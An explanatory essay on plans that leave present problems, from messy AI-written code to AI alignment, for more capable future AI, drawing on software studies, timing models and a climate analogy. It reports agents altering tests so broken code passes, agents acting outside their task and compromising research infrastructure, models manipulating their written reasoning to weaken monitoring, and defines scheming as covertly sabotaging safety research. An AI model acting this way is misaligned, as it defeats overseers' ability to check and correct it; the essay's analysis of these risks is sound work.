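# The risks of leaving present problems for more capable future AI

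## What it means to leave a problem for a future model

A deferral plan leaves a known problem unsolved because the people responsible for it expect a more capable artificial intelligence (AI) to solve it later. Software developers make such plans about messy code, and AI companies make them about the safety of their own future systems.

One example from software is Gas Town, an entirely AI-written program that runs dozens of AI coding assistants at once. Three days after its release, the programmer Steve Yegge (2026), in *The Future of Coding Agents*, called it fast, fun and "definitely sloppy". It needed a lot of manual steering. Yegge had never looked at the code and did not care to, according to a remark quoted in Maggie Appleton's *Gas Town’s Agent Patterns, Design Bottlenecks, and Vibecoding at Scale*, so he could not really fix it the usual way, by reading the code and rewriting the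 bad parts. He expected the trouble to fade over the year anyway, partly because AI would get smarter.

OpenAI has a similar plan for a much harder problem. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company said it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, partly because such a system could help solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. OpenAI also works on alignment now, and its newest systems are better aligned than earlier ones. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the field has no satisfactory theory of how AI systems carry what they learned in training into new situations, and will probably not get one soon without help from more powerful AI, so that part of the problem is left for a future model.

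### Models, agents, alignment and scheming

A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from an enormous set of numbers rather than rules written by a programmer. Developers start with numbers that produce nonsense, give the program examples and tasks, and adjust the numbers so that it does slightly better. They repeat this many times on a vast amount of computing hardware. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". Developers can test what a model does, but they cannot work out its behaviour from the numbers as an engineer could from a blueprint.

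An agent is a model that can use tools over many steps. When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the agent opens files, edits the code, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. Gas Town's workers are agents, and so are the systems that AI companies want to use for research.

Pachocki divides alignment into goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment is whether the AI tries to do what someone has asked of it. Value alignment is whether it holds to general principles when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or when the situation is unlike anything in its training. Value alignment is harder because training covers only so many situations, and more capable systems end up in stranger ones. Pachocki's example is a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people, but took other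 actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them.

Scheming is a more specific failure. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the word for an agent that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. An agent that alters a test so that its broken code passes has cheated, but one such cheat does not make it a schemer by this definition. An agent that deliberately did poor safety research so that its successor would share its hidden aim would be scheming.

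The possibility of scheming matters here because an AI company would be giving alignment work to the same kind of system the work is meant to make safe. In the programme that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, one generation of agents works with human researchers to align the next generation and to gather evidence that it is not scheming. That generation then does the same for its successor. The hope is that each jump in capability is small enough for the current agents to handle, and the whole chain depends on the first agents not being schemers.

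### The five parts of a deferral plan

A deferral plan has five parts: the problem, the awaited capability, the date it is expected, the people harmed in the meantime, and the fallback if the capability does not arrive.

Gas Town's problem was that it was unstable and built from code its maker could not vouch for. Appleton reports that work got lost, agents fixed the same bug several times, and designs went missing and had to be redone. OpenAI's problem is to make sure that systems more capable than today's keep to human values whether or not they believe anyone is watching. It is far harder to observe whether a very capable system has good values than to see that Gas Town has dropped a task.

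Yegge was waiting for a model that could do its job in Gas Town without constant prodding. Gas Town gives its agents fixed jobs (one hands out work, another merges the results), and the models of January 2026 did these jobs only roughly. Yegge also expected later models to know Gas Town from their training data. OpenAI is waiting for a system that can advance research on AI and on alignment under human supervision. By September 2026 it had what it calls a research intern, which carries out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's research staff were by then running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The plan still depends on further progress, because someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and people still chose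 the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

Yegge's date was the middle of 2026. By August of that year, Gas Town had fallen apart under a newer model, according to a post by Yegge quoted in Simon Willison (2026). OpenAI's date is March 2028, and it has met its earlier date of September 2026 for the research intern. Both dates are for the tool, however. OpenAI gives no date for solving alignment, and it warns that it cannot assume progress in alignment and safety will keep pace with capability.

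The harm falls on different people in the two cases. Yegge spent his own time steering Gas Town and paid its computing bills, which Appleton estimated at $2,000 to $5,000 a month. He also told everyone else, repeatedly and in large type, not to use it, and those who used it anyway had read the warning. People can't opt out of the effects of a poorly aligned AI system in the same way. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's training decisions, and Pachocki expects that agents will be able to break into all but the most secure computer systems.

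Yegge's fallback was the volunteers. They proposed more than 50 code changes within days of the launch, and he thought that the community could bring the program to maturity even if models stopped improving. OpenAI says that it will slow or stop the development of systems that it cannot make safe enough. In July 2026, for example, it paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. A restriction in August cut the computing power going to its newest class of models by a further 59 percent in a week, but work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity, so total computing use hardly changed.

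Those weeks show that OpenAI can interrupt its own work, but they are weak evidence that it could hold back for as long as an unsolved alignment problem might require. It would also be under pressure not to hold back. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other people's AI. Pachocki also wants outside enforcement by auditors, government agencies or international bodies, which would make the fallback depend less on one company's resolve.

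### Technical debt

Technical debt is the extra future work that a team creates by building software quickly instead of soundly. The term comes from *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), which describes a program that a small team rewrote part by part as it developed. Ward Cunningham wrote there that shipping code at the first attempt "is like going into debt".

The principal of the loan is the rewriting that the team has put off, the interest is the extra effort of working with code that is not quite right, and repayment is the rewrite. Suppose an online shop's program calculates sales tax in five places because copying the formula was quicker than organising it. The interest is that every change in the tax rate now takes five edits, and sooner or later somebody forgets one. Moving the calculation to a single place repays the principal and stops the interest. Cunningham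 thought a little debt was useful because it speeds up development, so long as the team repays it promptly. If left unpaid, it could bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

Many programmers took Ward Cunningham's debt metaphor as permission to write bad code now and tidy it later. Cunningham rejected that reading in *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, the transcript of a 2009 video. He meant the debt that arises as a team learns. The team writes a program that reflects what it understands at the time, learns more, and then repays the debt by rewriting the program to reflect its new understanding. If the team only ever adds features, the program ends up containing no understanding at all, and the interest on the debt stops all progress. The team can repay the debt only if the original code is clean enough to show what its author was thinking.

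Gas Town did not obviously meet that condition, and neither does any program that AI wrote and no person has read. In a 2025 passage that Willison reproduces, the developer Steve Krouse compared asking AI to fix code you don't understand to paying off one credit card with another. A year later, when models were better, the entrepreneur Charlie Graham took nearly the opposite view in *Stop worrying about technical debt*. He argued that technical debt used to last because cleaning it up was tedious and risky, and new features always took priority. Agents will do the cleanup in the background at any hour, so in his view the debt now lasts only until the next model comes out. He expected that within six months to a year AI would probably be able to rebuild much of today's code from scratch, with a cleaner design. He still keeps a good part of Cunningham's condition, because he thinks the code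 must have enough structure for an agent to understand what it is changing, and the overall architecture deserves thought at the start.

The debt metaphor fits alignment less neatly than it fits software. A software team can at least guess how long a rewrite would take, but nobody knows how much work a solution to alignment needs, so nobody can put a figure on the principal. Interest fits better if it includes both the growth of a postponed problem and the ongoing burden of living with it. Checking what models are doing is one problem that is growing while it is postponed. One of OpenAI's main ways of checking its models is to read the reasoning they write out before they answer. Pachocki reports that this check is becoming less dependable, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down and are getting better at manipulating it.

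### What deferral is not

Every team leaves some work undone, and usually this is ordinary prioritising. One way to tell whether a team is instead leaving a problem for a future model is to ask whether its plan would still work if AI models stopped improving tomorrow. Graham built rough first versions of two earlier products, Shop It To Me and Hawku, to get them in front of users, and teams of developers later rebuilt large parts of both. That plan needed no new invention, because developers who could do the rebuilding already existed. A plan to ship rough code in 2026 because a 2027 model will rebuild it would fail if the 2027 model were no better than the current one.

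Using today's AI on today's problem is not deferral, even when the problem is alignment. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that propose ideas and run experiments on an open question, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. The agents outperformed human researchers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since had Claude train other models by itself to do better on public tests of common alignment failures such as deception. In both cases, the work is done now and people can already examine the results. A company may do this and defer at the same time, as OpenAI does when it uses its AI research intern while it waits for the full AI researcher.

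Research that nobody can do until a certain system exists is the hardest case to distinguish from deferral. Researchers could not study how to monitor a model's written reasoning before there were models that reasoned in writing, and Pachocki says that advances in alignment have generally been bound up with advances in AI itself. Someone who waits for this reason needs the system to study and may still intend to do the research themselves, whereas a deferral plan leaves the work to the future system. Pachocki's essay contains both kinds of waiting. The monitoring research needed reasoning models to study, while the missing theory of generalisation needs, in Pachocki's view, more powerful AI to help develop it. The two are easy to confuse, and "it is too early to work on this" can be true when researchers lack the system they need to study but may only be a convenient excuse when they are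 waiting for its help.

People are tempted to defer work now because models improve within months, so a job that takes a lot of work today may soon take little. SingulariTea's *You’re Not Taking On Enough Tech Debt* compares this to the 1990s, when processors got faster so reliably that programmers could work on features and let the hardware make up for slow code. The blogger One Happy Fellow, in *The Subprime Technical Debt Crisis*, concedes that postponing work looks rational if you expect a big improvement every couple of months, but predicts a collapse when the improvements level off.

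Whether it makes sense to leave a particular problem for a future model depends on several questions. When is it worth waiting for a better tool? How does AI-written code create work for later, and do newer models clear the backlog? Which parts of alignment research do AI companies plan to hand over to AI, what have AI systems achieved there so far, and how could their work look right but be wrong? Will there be a time when AI is capable enough to help with safety and still safe enough to use, and will anyone use that opportunity? What happens if progress stalls or reverses, or if people lose access to the models they were counting on? Which abilities must people keep while they wait?

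## When waiting for a better tool pays

Some jobs finish sooner if they start later. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), showed this for computer simulations so large that they run for years. They assumed that the computing power a fixed budget can buy doubles every 18 months, the trend known as Moore's law, and that a researcher buys one machine and keeps it until the job ends. Take a job that would need N months on today's machine. If the researcher waits s months before buying, the job ends after

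s + N × 2^(−s/18) months.

Computers in this model get faster by just under 4 percent a month, so waiting a month cuts a job's running time by just under 4 percent. That saves more than the month spent waiting only if the job would take longer than about 26 months on a current machine. Shorter jobs finish soonest if they start immediately. For a job that would take 41.2 months, the best wait is a year. A researcher who waits that long and then buys a faster machine can run the job in 26 months, finishing 3.25 months ahead of a colleague who started at once.

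Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, did the same calculation for a voyage to Barnard's Star, six light years away. At 150 kilometres a second, the trip would take 12,000 years. If the attainable speed doubles every century, a crew that waits 690 years can make the trip in 100 and arrive 790 years from now, according to a passage from the paper on Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight. The best plan is to leave in about 635 years and travel for 145, according to Kennedy's figures, quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020). That crew arrives about ten years earlier, even though its ship is slower. A faster ship will overtake anyone who leaves before the best date, and leaving after it only delays arrival.

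The best date to start depends heavily on the growth rate. In *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, Heller (2017) traced top speeds from an 1804 steam locomotive to the Voyager 1 probe and found that they doubled about every 15 years. If that trend continues, a probe that could reach its target within 21.6 years should leave at once.

*The Longest Training Run*, by the research group Epoch AI, applies similar reasoning to AI itself, arguing that developers who spend very long training a model lose to those who start later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year and that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computing each year. At those rates, the longest sensible training run is 8.6 months.

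| Job | Time for the tool's speed to double | Start now if the job takes less than |
|---|---|---|
| Long computation (Gottbrath and colleagues) | 18 months | 26 months |
| Voyage to Barnard's Star (Kennedy) | 100 years | 145 years |
| Interstellar probe (Heller) | 15 years | 21.6 years |
| Training an AI model (Epoch AI) | about 6 months | 8.6 months |

Waiting saves time only if the job would now take longer than the doubling time of the tool's speed divided by about 0.69. The best moment to start is when the tool has improved enough to cut the job to that length.

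This arithmetic supports postponing only long software repairs. If AI halves the time a cleanup takes every six months, waiting gets the cleanup finished sooner only if it would take more than about nine months today. A team that puts off a two-week cleanup until next year will finish it later, however good next year's model is. The only reason for that team to wait is that it would rather spend those two weeks on something else and have a cheap agent do the cleanup afterwards.

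The wait calculation also assumes that the tool will improve whether or not anyone uses the present one. A reader commenting on Kennedy's paper at Centauri Dreams remembered running a computation for a year in 1982 on a $100,000 machine. A $400 home computer could later have done it in under two hours. But the reader learned from writing and testing the code, and if every customer had waited, nobody would have paid for developing faster machines. Trends also end, and *Simulations* (2012), which makes the same case for delaying computations, notes that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

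Kennedy's argument assumed steady growth, and he thought it irrational to delay a departure in the hope of a breakthrough. Some plans to leave problems for future AI rely on a steady trend, such as the falling cost of routine coding. Others need an AI to do a kind of work no AI has done before. OpenAI hopes more powerful AI will help supply a missing theory of how models generalise, which looks more like a breakthrough than the continuation of a trend.

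### The odds that a deferral plan needs

Kennedy's crew knows that the faster ship will come. People with a deferral plan don't know that about their AI, and their problem may grow while they wait. A simple model, purely illustrative, puts the two difficulties together. Fixing the problem now costs 1. The problem grows at rate i, while the cost of fixing any given amount of it falls at rate g as AI improves. An AI that is good enough arrives by time T with probability p. If it doesn't arrive, people must do the work themselves, and they pay k times the normal price because they have forgotten how the system works. Leaving aside any harm in the meantime, waiting is cheaper on average if

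p × e^((i−g)T) + (1−p) × k × e^(iT) < 1.

The left-hand part is the cost if the AI arrives, multiplied by the probability that it does, and the rest is the cost if it doesn't, multiplied by the probability of that. If the AI is certain to arrive, the result depends only on whether g is greater than i, that is, whether the tool improves faster than the problem grows.

Suppose a team waits one year, with i = 0.5 and g = 1.5. The mess grows by 65 percent over the year. If the AI arrives, cleaning up any given amount of it takes 78 percent less work, so the whole cleanup takes 0.37 times as much work as it would have at the start. If the AI doesn't arrive, the cleanup takes 1.65 times as much work if the team still remembers its code (k = 1), and 3.30 times as much if forgetting has doubled the work (k = 2). Waiting is the better bet if p, the probability that the AI arrives, is above about 51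 percent when k = 1, or about 78 percent when k = 2.

The cost of bugs and workarounds during the wait raises these numbers. If that cost is 0.2 over the year, the 51 percent becomes 66 percent. If it is more than 0.63, waiting loses money even when the AI is certain to come.

Now suppose that if the AI doesn't arrive in time, the result is an irreversible loss of 1,000 instead of a bigger repair bill. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the AI is more than 99.9 percent likely to arrive in time. Making the AI better barely changes this. If its work were free, the forgetful team's threshold would drop from 78 to 70 percent, but the threshold for the irreversible loss would stay at 99.9 percent, because nearly all of the expected loss comes from the chance that the AI doesn't arrive. So even with the same forecast of AI progress, waiting can be a sound bet for messy code and a very bad one for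 permanent harm. SingulariTea, who urges programmers to take more shortcuts, would still want few of them in rocket software but doesn't mind them in a help page that three people will see.

The 99.9 percent figure is too high a bar for waiting, though, because it assumes that acting today would certainly remove the danger, and nobody can guarantee that for alignment. If today's attempt has only an even chance of working, a later attempt made instead needs only about an even chance to be as good a choice.

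Usually, however, people can try now and try again later. Suppose the future AI has a 90 percent chance of solving the problem. The expected loss from relying on it alone is about 100, so present work that costs 1 is worth doing if it has even a 1 percent chance of solving the problem first. With stakes this high, a good chance of future help is a poor reason to do nothing now, though it may justify being selective about which work to do.

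### What to do early and what to leave

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered whether to work now or later on existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. The main reason to delay is that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, a problem Ord calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade making one sort of AI safe may find that the danger lay elsewhere, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that later tools make it easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

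Other work is worth less when it is done late. Changing direction does more good the sooner it happens, and so does training, because people have longer to use the skill. Recruits can bring in more recruits, so an hour spent building a movement early might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in sequence, and extra workers can't fully make up for a late start. Ord calls this serial depth and was less certain of it than of anything else in the essay, because examples from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

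Serial depth, the number of steps that must be done one after another, matters a good deal for plans to leave research to AI. A company can run thousands of agents in parallel, but they help less if each step depends on the result of the one before. Agents that think faster than people would shorten some of the steps, but not an experiment that takes a month to run.

In 2014, Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on setting direction, building skills and recruiting, and do more of the direct research afterwards. The advice relied on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher gave even odds by 2050, so most of the risk seemed 25 to 35 years away. That decade is now over, and by Ord's own reasoning the balance has shifted towards direct research, because researchers can see the systems in question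 much more clearly and recruitment has less time to produce results. Even in 2014, Ord made an exception for early research that would show whether a danger was real or draw other researchers to it. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord has since argued that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and that people should account for this uncertainty when choosing a mix of work.

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask which problems people can leave to AI. They think AI may well compress a century of technological progress into a decade, along with all the problems that progress brings. One response is that only alignment needs work today. On this view, a badly misaligned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would take over and make the other problems irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve them.

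MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that waiting for more capable AI makes sense for some problems. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, a chemist who searches for drug candidates by hand makes a difference only until the AI arrives. They also expect nanotechnology to come late, so they would leave most preparation for it until later, but they want at least a few people to learn the subject now.

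MacAskill and Moorhouse reject waiting when the problem would arrive before the more capable AI. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control the superintelligence that came later. Other problems will arrive later but can only be prevented early. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last major space agreement has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Negotiating a treaty or replacing a political leader can also take years, however good the advice.

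Their best example is a deal between the United States and China to share the benefits of superintelligence and respect each other's sovereignty, whichever of them builds it first. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power to a 20 percent chance of having all of it, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to sign. The cost model leaves this out because it assumes that the effort a solution takes falls smoothly for as long as people wait. This deal might get easier to reach for years, as AI gets better at drafting and checking agreements, and then become impossible when one country wins.

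Alignment is a special case in the Forethought paper's scheme because it must be solved before an aligned superintelligence can exist to work on it. Any AI help has to come from weaker systems, as in the generation-by-generation programme that Bowkis and colleagues sketch. The Forethought paper also recommends work that would make useful AI help available sooner, such as collecting good data, framing questions clearly and removing procurement rules that would stop officials from using AI. A software team does much the same when it writes careful tests now that a later agent can use to check its repairs.

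### When everyone waits for the same rescue

The cost model treats each plan's risk as independent, but companies waiting for the same few AI models share a risk. Suppose that a thousand companies each postpone a cleanup, and each has a 10 percent chance that the AI it needs won't arrive. If those chances were independent, about a hundred companies would have to do the work themselves, and they could hire engineers from the other nine hundred. Because they are all waiting for the same models, there is instead a 90 percent chance that none of them has to do the work and a 10 percent chance that all thousand need the same engineers in the same month. Each company's p is unchanged, but its k is much higher, and no company could discover this by studying its own code.

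Something like this has happened in climate policy. Around 87 percent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) scenarios for limiting warming to 2°C, and all of those for 1.5°C, include "negative emissions", the removal of carbon dioxide from the air, according to *Ethics of negative emissions*. Anderson and Peters (2016) examined 76 of the 2°C scenarios. In many of them, the planned removal was about as large as the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that humanity could still emit within that limit. The main method was to grow plants, burn them for energy and bury the carbon dioxide. This would typically have needed one to two times the area of India, and in 2016 only one large demonstration facility existed.

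The scenarios came out this way partly because, as Anderson and Peters explain, modellers often assume perfect knowledge of future technologies and give less weight to future costs. In the cost model above, that amounts to setting p at 1. If removal works as planned, slower emissions cuts today lead to a small and temporary overshoot of the temperature goals. If it doesn't, the world could be on a path to about 4°C of warming, and vulnerable communities that emitted little will suffer most. Anderson and Peters called this "an unjust and high-stakes gamble".

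They also thought the gamble would change people's behaviour. Removing carbon in the distant future is politically more appealing than making steep cuts now, so the promise of removal lets governments put off the cuts, which leaves more carbon to remove. Economists call this moral hazard: people who expect protection from a risk take less care to avoid it. In the cost model, i rises because people believe p is high.

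Lackner (2016), in *The promise of negative emissions*, replied that Anderson and Peters had no evidence that faith in carbon removal had delayed any other measure. The published exchange also compared removal to a life preserver, which is worth throwing even if the rescue may fail. Anderson and Peters answered, in Geoengineering Monitor's summary, that relying on removal is like knowingly letting someone jump into a raging torrent because an undeveloped technology might save them. Edenhofer, Franks and colleagues (2024) also make a respectable economic case for removal in *The Economics of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, arguing that it lowers the total cost of climate policy by giving countries more choice about when and where to act.

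Lackner's objection is still a good one. Bednar (2025), in *Beyond Emissions Trading to a Negative Carbon Economy*, describes how successive rounds of IPCC scenarios reached stricter temperature goals with the help of future removal while global emissions kept growing. This is what one would expect if the promise of removal were weakening present effort, but governments might have been just as slow without it. Markusson et al., in *Beyond 'doing both'* (2026), find that people now rarely propose removal openly as a substitute for quick cuts, although many scenarios in effect allow a slower move away from fossil fuels. They also criticise the usual reassurance that the world needs both removal and quick cuts as empty when nobody explains what it means in practice.

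Anderson and Peters supported research on carbon removal, and possibly its use, so long as governments planned their emission cuts on the assumption that it would not work at scale. That rule is sensible for anyone who plans to leave a problem for later, but it can lead them to do a lot of work that turns out to be unnecessary. It is also harder to follow for alignment than for climate, because governments already know many ways to cut emissions, while nobody yet knows how to align a system much more capable than today's. An AI company that planned as if no help were coming would have to be ready not to build such a system.

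Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, took nearly the opposite view at an AI summit in Washington in 2024. Business Insider's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt says we should go all in* (2024) quotes him as saying that "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway" and "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". If the goals are out of reach, present effort is unlikely to succeed and betting on AI looks better. But AI is part of the reason the problem is growing. The same article reports a McKinsey forecast that data centres' demand for power would roughly double to 35 gigawatts by 2030, and Elsayed-Ali (2025) notes that emissions had already risen by 48 percent at Google and 29 percent at Microsoft. The cost model has separate numbers for how fast the problem grows and how fast the tool improves, but building more data centres raises both. Alignment has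 the same difficulty, because a more capable model is better at alignment research but also harder to align.

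## How AI-written code stores up work

In the previous section's model, a postponed problem grows at a rate i. When agents write most of a program, i depends partly on how fast they write it. If every hundred new lines leave ten minutes of work for later, a team that adds code ten times as fast also accumulates that work ten times as fast, even if its code is no worse than a person's. Agents also leave some kinds of work for later more often than people do.

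### From one request to a backlog

Suppose someone asks an agent to add gift cards to the online shop whose program already calculates sales tax in five places. The agent searches the code and reads the files that look relevant, but it may miss the existing tax formula and write a sixth copy. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of duplication in 617 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from an open-source project called crewAI. For each request, they compared the new functions with those already in the program and kept the closest match. They compared meaning rather than text because they expected agents to rewrite existing logic in different words where people would copy and paste it. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the closest matches averaged 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. The study covers only one project, and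 a close match doesn't prove that the new function was unnecessary.

Next, the shop starts selling abroad. A good programmer would move the tax calculation into one component before adding countries, but adding another "if" to each formula is quicker. *Beyond the 'Diff'*, a 2026 paper on "agentic entropy", attributes such problems to the limited amount of a program that an agent can keep in view. The agent gets its own part right but breaks a pattern that the rest of the system relies on.

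*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures what happens when an agent has to keep building on its own code. It has 36 problems, split into 196 steps. At each step the agent gets a new requirement and the code it wrote at the step before, but no record of the earlier conversation. The requirements describe what the program must do and leave the design to the agent. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for two more programming languages, and later for another three. An agent that scatters rules about Python through its first version has to rewrite them twice.

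The main measure, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function counts for

complexity × √(number of lines),

where complexity is the number of independent paths through the function, roughly one more than its number of decision points. Erosion is the total for functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the total for all functions. A function with 16 paths and 100 lines counts for 160, and one with 4 paths and 25 lines counts for 20. A program made of one 16-path function and eight 4-path functions therefore has an erosion of 0.5.

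Erosion rose in 77 percent of runs, and the average number of complicated functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, with the same two branches repeated for each of seven command-line options. Agents' programs had an average erosion of 0.68, compared with 0.34 for 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion also rose in 53 percent of those projects, so some of the increase is normal as software gets older. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because they worked alone and were told only to solve the problem.

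When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid wordy and over-engineered code, its erosion score fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 percent. For two of the three models given these instructions, the code started out better but still got worse over successive steps.

Newer models have made uneven progress. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard for the same benchmark, also tracks verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicates or match a known wasteful pattern. At its highest effort setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 0.16, slightly better than the human projects' average of 0.19, but its erosion is 0.56, worse than GPT-5.5's. So newer models may be writing less of the padding that programmers complain about while still piling new logic into old functions.

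Ordinary tests don't catch this. A test gives the shop's program an order and checks the total, and a program with six tax formulas passes as easily as a program with one. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports results with and without a check on design. GPT-5.5 solved 56.8 percent of tasks on the basic count, but only 15.9 percent when its solutions also had to meet design standards. Claude Fable 5 solved fewer tasks on the basic count, 46.5 percent, but more with the design standards, 29.1 percent. These are a company's figures for its own benchmark, and people can disagree about what counts as good design, so they illustrate the gap but don't establish its size. Still, a team that chose its model by test results alone could easily end up with the one that designs code less well.

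Somebody then has to review the change, which may be very large. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, cite an Anthropic compiler project in which Claude added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. They think people are unlikely to thoroughly review all the code that arrives at that rate. Huang and colleagues found that reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests contained less anger and disgust than their comments on people's, even though the agents' code was more redundant. That may only mean that reviewers are less inclined to get angry with a machine. Practitioners' accounts in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) suggest that review detects lost understanding only when reviewers ask about the reasoning behind a change as well as whether it works. If an agent wrote the change, the person who submitted it may not know the reasoning.

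Finally, another agent comes to work on the shop, finds six tax formulas, and may assume that this is how the project's code should be written. This step has the least evidence behind it. The closest evidence concerns instruction files, which teams write to tell agents how to work on a project. In the experiments in *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents almost always ran an outdated test command from such a file, and they followed an outdated procedure in about two thirds of runs. They mentioned the source of the outdated path in only 2 of 133 runs, so a person checking their work would rarely have learned the cause. Outdated files are probably common. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues found in *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) that companies never changed 74 percent of their AI configuration files after adding them. But an agent has more reason to obey an instruction than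 to imitate a formula, so it may copy bad code less readily.

### What happened in real projects

GitClear, a company that analyses software projects, raised the early alarm about AI code. It found that duplicated blocks of code increased eightfold between 2020 and 2024, and that churn, or code that is soon rewritten or deleted, doubled. But a count of all code over four years can't separate the effect of AI from other changes. When later researchers compared projects that adopted AI with similar projects that did not, the increase in duplicated lines largely disappeared.

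*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, 2025) studied Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. It matched 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 that had been developing in a similar way but had not adopted it, then compared how the two groups changed. A follow-up, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), used the same method for agents that submit whole pull requests. It analyzed projects with no earlier sign of an AI editor separately from projects that already used one. Both studies counted warnings from static analysis, software that scans code for suspicious patterns without running it.

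| Projects that adopted AI | Number | Warnings | Complexity | Duplicated lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor (He and colleagues) | 806 | +30% | +42% | No clear change |
| Agents, no earlier AI editor (Agarwal and colleagues) | 401 | +18% | +35% | No clear change |
| Agents, after an AI editor (Agarwal and colleagues) | 117 | +19%, not statistically significant | +43% | No clear change |

The result for duplicated lines is consistent with the redundancy in crewAI, because tools that look for matching text will miss a sixth tax formula if the agent has written it differently.

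In a study by He and colleagues, Cursor users added three to five times as much code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. The increases in warnings and code complexity lasted. Part of these increases came from the larger amount of code. In a second model that tracked each codebase's growth more closely, Cursor no longer had a clear effect on warnings, and the estimated increase in complexity fell to about 9 percent.

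By a rough estimate from the same model, doubling a project's complexity cut the amount of code it added the next month by about 65 percent. That effect is large, but it doesn't explain why the speed gain vanished so soon, because complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the gain. He and colleagues suspect that many developers got frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Their data also don't measure how heavily each project used Cursor, and the models of early 2025 were much weaker than today's.

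How a team uses agents may greatly affect how complex its code becomes. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues reanalysed the projects where agents were the first AI tool, they found that complexity rose by 53 percent in projects with no AI instructions on file and by 27 percent in those with some. They offer the link between instructions and complexity only as a hypothesis to test. Teams that write instructions for their agents are probably careful in other ways too, which could also explain the difference.

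Liu and colleagues tracked individual flaws instead of project averages, running static analysis before and after each of 302,600 changes that AI tools had made in 6,299 projects. About 9 percent of the changes introduced at least one flaw, and nine out of ten flaws made code harder to maintain without breaking it. Of the flaws they could track, 22.7 percent were still there in the latest version. The figure was almost the same for flaws more than nine months old, as one would expect if developers fix a flaw early or not at all.

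The same AI-written changes fixed slightly more maintainability problems than they introduced, but they introduced about one and a half times as many security problems as they fixed. Liu and colleagues don't compare these figures with similar ones for human programmers, so their data show that AI-written code leaves work behind, but not that it leaves more than human-written code does.

The best evidence against alarm is *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), a controlled trial with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. One group added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI help and some without. Other developers then extended that code without AI. They took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not AI had helped write the code they received. Borg works for a company that sells code analysis and is unlikely to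 gain from this result.

The trial used late-2024 tools, a programmer supervised every change, and each program went through one round of extension. In the benchmark, agents worked unsupervised for up to eight rounds. A single supervised change may well leave little extra work while a long series of unsupervised ones leaves a lot.

### If machines do the maintenance

Duplicated code is hard to maintain when a person has to remember all six tax formulas, but an agent can find and change them in a minute. The limit of 10 paths per function is likewise based on what people can comfortably follow. Much of the technical debt in these studies may therefore be a problem only if people have to maintain the code.

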